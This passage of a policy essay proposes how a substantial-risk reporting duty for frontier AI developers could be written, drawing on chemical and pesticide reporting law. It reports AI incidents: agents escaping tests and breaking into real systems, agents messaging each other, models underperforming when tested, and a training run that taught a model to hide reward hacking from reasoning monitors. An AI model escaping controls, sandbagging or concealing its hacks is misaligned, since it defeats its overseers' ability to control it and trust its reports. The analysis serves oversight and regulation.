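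A reporting duty would have given California details of the serious incidents that came to light later, without a subpoena. It would have helped less with incidents that nobody had noticed. Anthropic could not have reported a break-in recorded in a transcript that no one had read, and it is hard to say how many of 481 million transcripts a prudent company should search. OpenAI had software that could read its models' reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

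## How a substantial-risk duty for AI developers could be written

Reporting failed at different points in the chemical cases and the AI incidents, so studying both gives a good idea of what could go wrong with a duty for AI developers.

| Case | Who held the finding | How it came out | Delay | Reason for silence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, PFOA in cord blood | Medical staff, later company lawyers | A farmer's lawsuit | 20 years | It only confirmed animal data | Most of a $16.5 million settlement |
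| DuPont, PFOA in tap water | Senior executives | The same lawsuit | 17 years | EPA already knew of PFOA nearby | A small part of the same settlement |
| Firms in the 1991 audit programme | Staff at about 125 firms | The firms searched their files | Up to 15 years | The firms' own assessments found little risk | At most $1 million a firm |
| Elementis, lung cancer | One official | An EPA subpoena | 6 years | The cancer was already well known | None, after an appeal |
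| 3M, PFOS in the public's blood | 3M's staff | 3M's own notice | Months | None | 3M gave up PFOS two years later |
| DuPont, GenX in animals | DuPont, then EPA | DuPont's 16 notices | 8 years at EPA after the last notice | EPA gave none | A toxicity assessment |
| OpenAI, agents escaping tests | Separate internal teams | The Hugging Face break-in | 3 months | Staff thought they had fixed the flaw | Subpoenas and a lawsuit by California |
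| Anthropic, models entering real systems | Nobody, as the transcripts were unread | The company's own search | Unknown | Nobody had looked | An outside investigation |

Besides defining what is reportable, the drafter has to decide who counts as knowing it, which known risks to exempt, whether firms must look for new ones, and what the authority must do with a report. A broader trigger would not have changed the outcome of the GenX notices, because EPA received them and left them in its files. A shorter deadline would not have helped Anthropic, because it did not know what its transcripts contained. Elementis knew what information it had, but an exemption meant it did not have to report it.

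### Where chemicals are a poor guide

If one laboratory finds that 40 milligrams per kilogram of a chemical kills half its rats, another can check the result. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of a dose, because what a model can do depends on the prompts, the tools and the amount of computing used in the test. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", and competent testers could disagree about "many" and "hardened". A model, unlike a rat, may also behave differently because it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

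PFOA did not change between 1981 and 2005, but developers replace their AI models every few months. A finding about one model can soon be out of date, though the danger usually remains after the model is replaced. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to the AI Security Institute, which cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps so quickly. If they do match them that quickly, an authority has about four months to prepare before people whom no developer can cut off have the same ability.

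Secrecy is also more complicated for AI, because a notice that includes the prompts for making a nerve agent might help someone poison people, whereas publishing a rat study would not. The number of firms and the pace of testing differ too. About 35 chemical firms a year send EPA notices, mostly from tests that take weeks or years. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, but each can run thousands of tests in a day.

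### Proposals from 2024

Two detailed proposals were written while President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the federal government the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report test results, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities to government, and share much of this with one another and with independent experts. The framework could begin as a voluntary commitment or form part of a regulation. The paper leaves open whether a report should be due at a set time or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk.

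*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system modelled on cybersecurity, where someone who discovers a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. "Finders" would send evidence of a dangerous AI capability to a government "coordinator", which would pass it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on it. Some reports would be mandatory. Of the bills now in Congress, Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would do most to put this idea into law, because it covers dangerous capabilities as well as incidents.

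### A general standard or a list of results

Section 8(e) sets a general standard, "substantial risk", which EPA explains in guidance. Federal pesticide law also began with a general standard. Section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act requires a company with a registered pesticide to submit any "additional factual information regarding unreasonable adverse effects". But EPA later spelled out that requirement in a detailed, binding rule.

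Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information*, a toxicity study is reportable if it shows an adverse effect that differs from all previously submitted studies in one of several ways:

- in a different organ or tissue;
- at a lower dose, or after a shorter exposure or delay;
- more often;
- in a different species, strain, sex or generation;
- by a different route of exposure.

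A junior toxicologist can apply this list without deciding whether the pesticide is dangerous. Because the test is comparative, it also does not require agreement on what dose is dangerous, which makes it a promising approach for AI. A similar rule could require a developer to report when a model performs a listed dangerous task that no earlier reported model could perform, or performs a listed task much more cheaply, more reliably or with less human help than earlier reported models.

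The danger is that every new model will beat the last one at something. EPA dealt with a similar problem by setting minimum differences. For example, a new study of acute toxicity in wildlife counts if it finds harm at a level at least 50% lower than earlier studies of similar species did.

A detailed list of what must be reported can take years to write. EPA published its first interpretation of Section 6(a)(2) in 1978, but the detailed rule didn't take effect until June 1998. In between, EPA produced an enforcement policy, a proposal, a redraft and a 1985 interpretive rule that, according to its *Reporting Requirements For Risk/Benefit Information* (1997), may never have come into force. AI developers would release dozens of models in that time.

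A list also covers only what its drafters thought of. Few people drafting one in early 2026 would have included "agents leave messages for one another", which was OpenAI's first warning. The better choice is a general standard that binds from the first day, plus a list of results that always trigger the duty. The authority should be able to extend that list quickly. The pesticide rule similarly includes a category for "other information".

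A list would also answer much of the complaint that a substantial-risk duty is too vague. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Under a vague duty, companies may report too much, to avoid penalties, or too little, if they fear that a report will fall outside the law's protections. A list would settle the common cases, and firms could ask the authority about the hard ones, as chemical firms ask EPA.

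#### Would there be too many reports?

The pesticide programme shows how many reports such a duty can produce. The National Law Review reported that EPA expected submissions under Section 6(a)(2) to rise from 93,000 to about 108,000, almost 200 times the recent yearly number of Section 8(e) notices. EPA attributed the increase mainly to incident reports, which any pesticide user can trigger by complaining to the manufacturer. According to EPA's *Adverse Effects Reporting*, the agency dropped a requirement to report incidents that had not caused harm but might later.

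A duty limited to findings of severe risk from a few developers would produce far fewer reports. If ten developers each sent 100 reports a year and a specialist spent 50 hours on each, the work would take about 28 full-time staff, which a national government could afford. Fifty hours is seven times as long as EPA spends on a chemical notice. An AI duty should still cover near misses, even though EPA dropped them for pesticides, because OpenAI's three warnings before the break-in were all near misses.

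### Who counts as knowing

The pesticide rule treats a company as having information once any officer, employee or agent has it, if that person works on developing, testing, selling or registering the product or could reasonably be expected to receive such information. This is close to the Section 8(e) rule. Applied to AI, the pesticide rule would treat OpenAI's separate teams as one company.

The pesticide rule also covers the conclusions and opinions of people the company employs or hires, if they bear on the product's risks. A similar rule for AI developers would make a safety researcher's memo reportable even if managers disagreed with it. But staff may stop writing such memos, as DuPont's lawyers encouraged employees to do. EPA exempts lawyers' professional legal judgments but not the facts behind them, so DuPont could have withheld its lawyers' advice but not its chart of pregnant workers.

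A duty for AI developers would also have to settle how to treat records that only software has checked, a problem neither chemical law had to solve. A developer's monitoring system may flag thousands of transcripts a day. A workable rule would treat the developer as knowing about a serious flag after, say, seven days, even if no one had opened it. For records that no system has checked, the law could require developers to search a random sample regularly. It would be unfair to require a developer to know everything in hundreds of millions of transcripts, but a developer should not benefit from switching off its monitoring.

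### How fast

The pesticide rule sets a 30-day reporting deadline, as Section 8(e) does. A firm may take up to 90 days after a short study, or a year after a long one, to complete its analysis. But if a serious effect appears partway through and the firm can reasonably attribute it to the pesticide, the firm must report it within 30 days of first having that information.

Thirty days is too slow for AI because it is a quarter of the four months open models take to catch up. A developer can report much faster. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote in a notice about its forthcoming Astra model, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, that it had concluded "last night that we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A duty could require a short factual notice within 72 hours and the full data within 30 days. Both periods should start when the firm has the information, because otherwise it could delay reporting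 by putting off a conclusion.

Fast reports will sometimes be wrong, like 3M's report of eye defects in rats. Under the pesticide rule, a company need not report a conclusion if it finds before the deadline that the conclusion was based on faulty data or a miscalculation. Every author it can reasonably reach must admit the error in writing, and correcting the error must leave nothing to report. A 72-hour deadline leaves little time for this, so an AI duty should let developers withdraw a notice later on the same terms. EPA does not expect pesticide companies to verify incidents before reporting them, and it accepts that a company may dispute its own report.

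### Known risks

Elementis withheld its cancer study while a regulator was deciding how much chromium workers could breathe. The pesticide rule covers this situation. If EPA has formally reviewed a pesticide within the past five years because of a particular effect, the company must submit any study showing that effect, even if the study only confirms what EPA already knows. When a review begins, the company has 30 days to submit everything the review makes reportable.

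An AI duty could use the same mechanism. Developers often see models cheat on tests, so reporting every case would be pointless. But once an authority opened an inquiry into cheating or proposed a rule about it, developers would have to report results confirming that models cheat. They should also keep a dated list of results they decided not to report, with a brief reason for each.

The duty could reasonably exempt published findings, but only if the authority can find them. The pesticide rule exempts an article if a recognised scientific database includes an abstract that clearly identifies the pesticide. An AI developer might mention an alarming result once in a report of several hundred pages, so it should have to send the authority the relevant passage to claim the exemption.

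### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell's model shows that a duty to report can discourage testing, and Kolt and colleagues raise the same concern about AI developers. Pesticide companies are less able to avoid bad news by not testing, because they cannot sell a product until they have given EPA data showing that it meets the legal standard, and EPA can later demand more data. The reporting duty in section 6(a)(2) then covers what the required tests did not anticipate.

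An AI law could require developers to run a minimum set of tests before they release a model or use it internally on a large scale. This would make it harder for them to deliberately avoid learning about risks, although a fixed set of tests soon becomes outdated and developers may train their models to do well on it. The law could also require a developer that has reported a first sign of serious risk to run the obvious follow-up test or explain why not, which would address cases like DuPont's shelved pregnancy study. Government testers could run some of these tests, which is more practical with a handful of developers than with thousands of chemicals.

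### Penalties that grow with delay

The law should state that each day a developer fails to report is a new violation. EPA had to argue this point for years, and California's law leaves it unclear. The law should also allow the full penalty without proof that the failure to report disrupted the authority's work. EPA's policy requires such proof.

Even with a daily fine, longer silence eventually costs a firm less, because firms discount money they will pay decades later. Charging interest on the fines would prevent this. If the law added 8% annual interest to each day's $25,000 fine from the day it fell due, 20 years of silence would cost a firm with an 8% discount rate about $93 million, valued on the day of the finding, instead of $39 million.

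Pesticide companies also risk losing the right to sell a product. EPA warned in 1997 that it could cancel a pesticide's registration over serious or repeated failures to report. An AI authority could make a similar threat only if developers needed its approval to release a model, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require.

Kolt and colleagues would protect developers from legal liability arising from what they report. Some protection is sensible. A notice should not count as an admission of fault, and prompt reporting should reduce any fine. But protecting a developer from its victims' lawsuits would go too far. Such lawsuits gave DuPont a much stronger financial reason to prevent harm than the penalties for failing to report did.

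### Employees and outside testers

EPA learned about the eaglets from Rich Purdy, who had already decided to resign from 3M. Employees should be able to pass on a finding without giving up their careers. Under Section 8(e) reporting procedures, companies owe employees a written reply that reminds them they can go to EPA directly. Drafters could copy this provision for AI developers.

It is harder to decide what the law should require of outside testers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up a clear procedure for independent researchers to report dangerous capabilities, as software companies do for security flaws. That works if the developer wants to know about them, but a law could also cancel any contract term that prevents a tester from telling the authority about a severe risk. It could even require testers to report, though developers might then hire the ones least likely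 to find anything. Giving testers a right to report, with protection from being sued, seems safer.

### An authority that can act

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal power to respond, and independence. Few bodies have all four, so Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised agencies might each receive reports in their own field, but a developer with an unusual finding may not know where to send it. O'Brien and colleagues' single coordinator avoids this problem, provided that named agencies are responsible for each type of risk. They found no agency clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by models.

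The case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows why it matters which agencies receive a notice. The company had held the model back because of its hacking ability. Axios reported in the spring of 2026 that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to it, but CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks from hackers, did not. EPA had a similar problem on a larger scale, when thousands of chemical submissions had yet to be forwarded. A law can set deadlines for the authority as well as the firm, such as seven days to forward a notice and 60 days to record its decision.

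Other developers also need some of the information. Anthropic began searching its transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found break-ins of its own. Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing safety findings only with developers that contribute theirs. This encourages companies to join a voluntary scheme, but if reporting is compulsory, there is little reason to withhold a warning from anyone who can use it safely.

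### What to publish

Publishing reports in full would reveal dangerous methods, but keeping them completely secret would let the authority ignore them without anyone noticing, as EPA largely did with GenX. Kolt and colleagues propose varying the detail by reader. Government would see how a developer built its model, while other developers and outside experts would see the risks and safeguards, sometimes without the company's name. They admit that readers might guess the name from the tests, and readers usually would, because there are so few developers.

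The authority could publish an index that gives each report's date, the developer, the general type of risk and what the authority did. An entry such as "Help with chemical weapons, reported 3 March, under review" would not help anyone make a weapon, but it would let a journalist or legislator ask in June why the review is still open. The authority could delay an entry if even that much detail would help an attacker.

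Developers in the United States might object that the duty violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that part of a California law probably did so by making social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report test results is easier to defend because it concerns measurements and, if the notice to the regulator is confidential, compels no public statement. The drafter can reduce the legal risk further by requiring the data without requiring developers to declare that the model is dangerous. Developers could still argue in the same notice that the result means little.

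### A draft test

These choices could produce a duty like the following. A frontier developer must notify the authority within 72 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its models presents a substantial risk of severe harm, even if no harm has occurred. Three results always count:

1. A model performs a task on the authority's list of dangerous tasks that no earlier reported model could perform, or does so in less than half the time or at less than half the cost.
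2. A model gets around its developer's controls and reaches a real system, or does so again after a fix.
3. A safeguard or monitoring method works materially less well than the developer has told the authority or the public.

#### The simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on simulated networks. The hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), it had stronger security than an earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

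| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The GPT-6 Astra result meets the first item if breaking into a hardened company network is on the list. The result was also new, although OpenAI might call it corroborative because it had warned in August that it could not rule out Critical ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws, but left open whether it could successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was closer to such a target than earlier tests.

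GPT-6.2 Astra did nothing on this network that its predecessor had not done, but it took 64% less time and cost 61% less. Both reductions are more than half, so OpenAI would have to report this result even if the authority already had the predecessor's.

OpenAI could point out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. It could add that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start, both of which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. These points belong in the notice, but they do not excuse withholding it, just as a chemical firm cannot withhold a rat study because the dose was high. They do affect what the authority should do, because the result is weak evidence of how well the public version would do against a defended company.

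The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the result on 1 December. If OpenAI received the result on the last day of testing, a 72-hour notice would have been due on 16 November, 15 days before publication. A 30-day notice would not have been due until 13 December, after publication. An American authority could not assume that a British one would tell it sooner. Still, the duty would have added fairly little here, because a government body ran the test and OpenAI had publicly rated the model as Critical at its launch. The duty would matter much more if a developer had found the same thing alone.

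#### The training error at Google

On 13 October 2026, Google described a different kind of finding in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the longer safety report. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. In one small training run, a penalty for "reward hacking" (scoring well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

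Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

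The result does not meet the first two items, because the model gained no dangerous ability and reached no real system. It comes closer to meeting the third, because someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. But Google said that the run was not part of any production model. Unless Google had told the authority that it relied on this method for this model, it probably would not have to report the result.

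The answer would change if the same error had affected a model in use. Google could not then cite OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, which studied training against this kind of monitor, to argue that the effect was already known. The third item concerns whether a safeguard works as well as the developer has claimed, and earlier research on another company's model would not settle that question. Google would have 72 hours to report from when its staff understood, or reasonably should have understood, what the figures showed. If the authority had meanwhile accepted Google's monitoring as evidence that the model was safe, it would need to review that decision.
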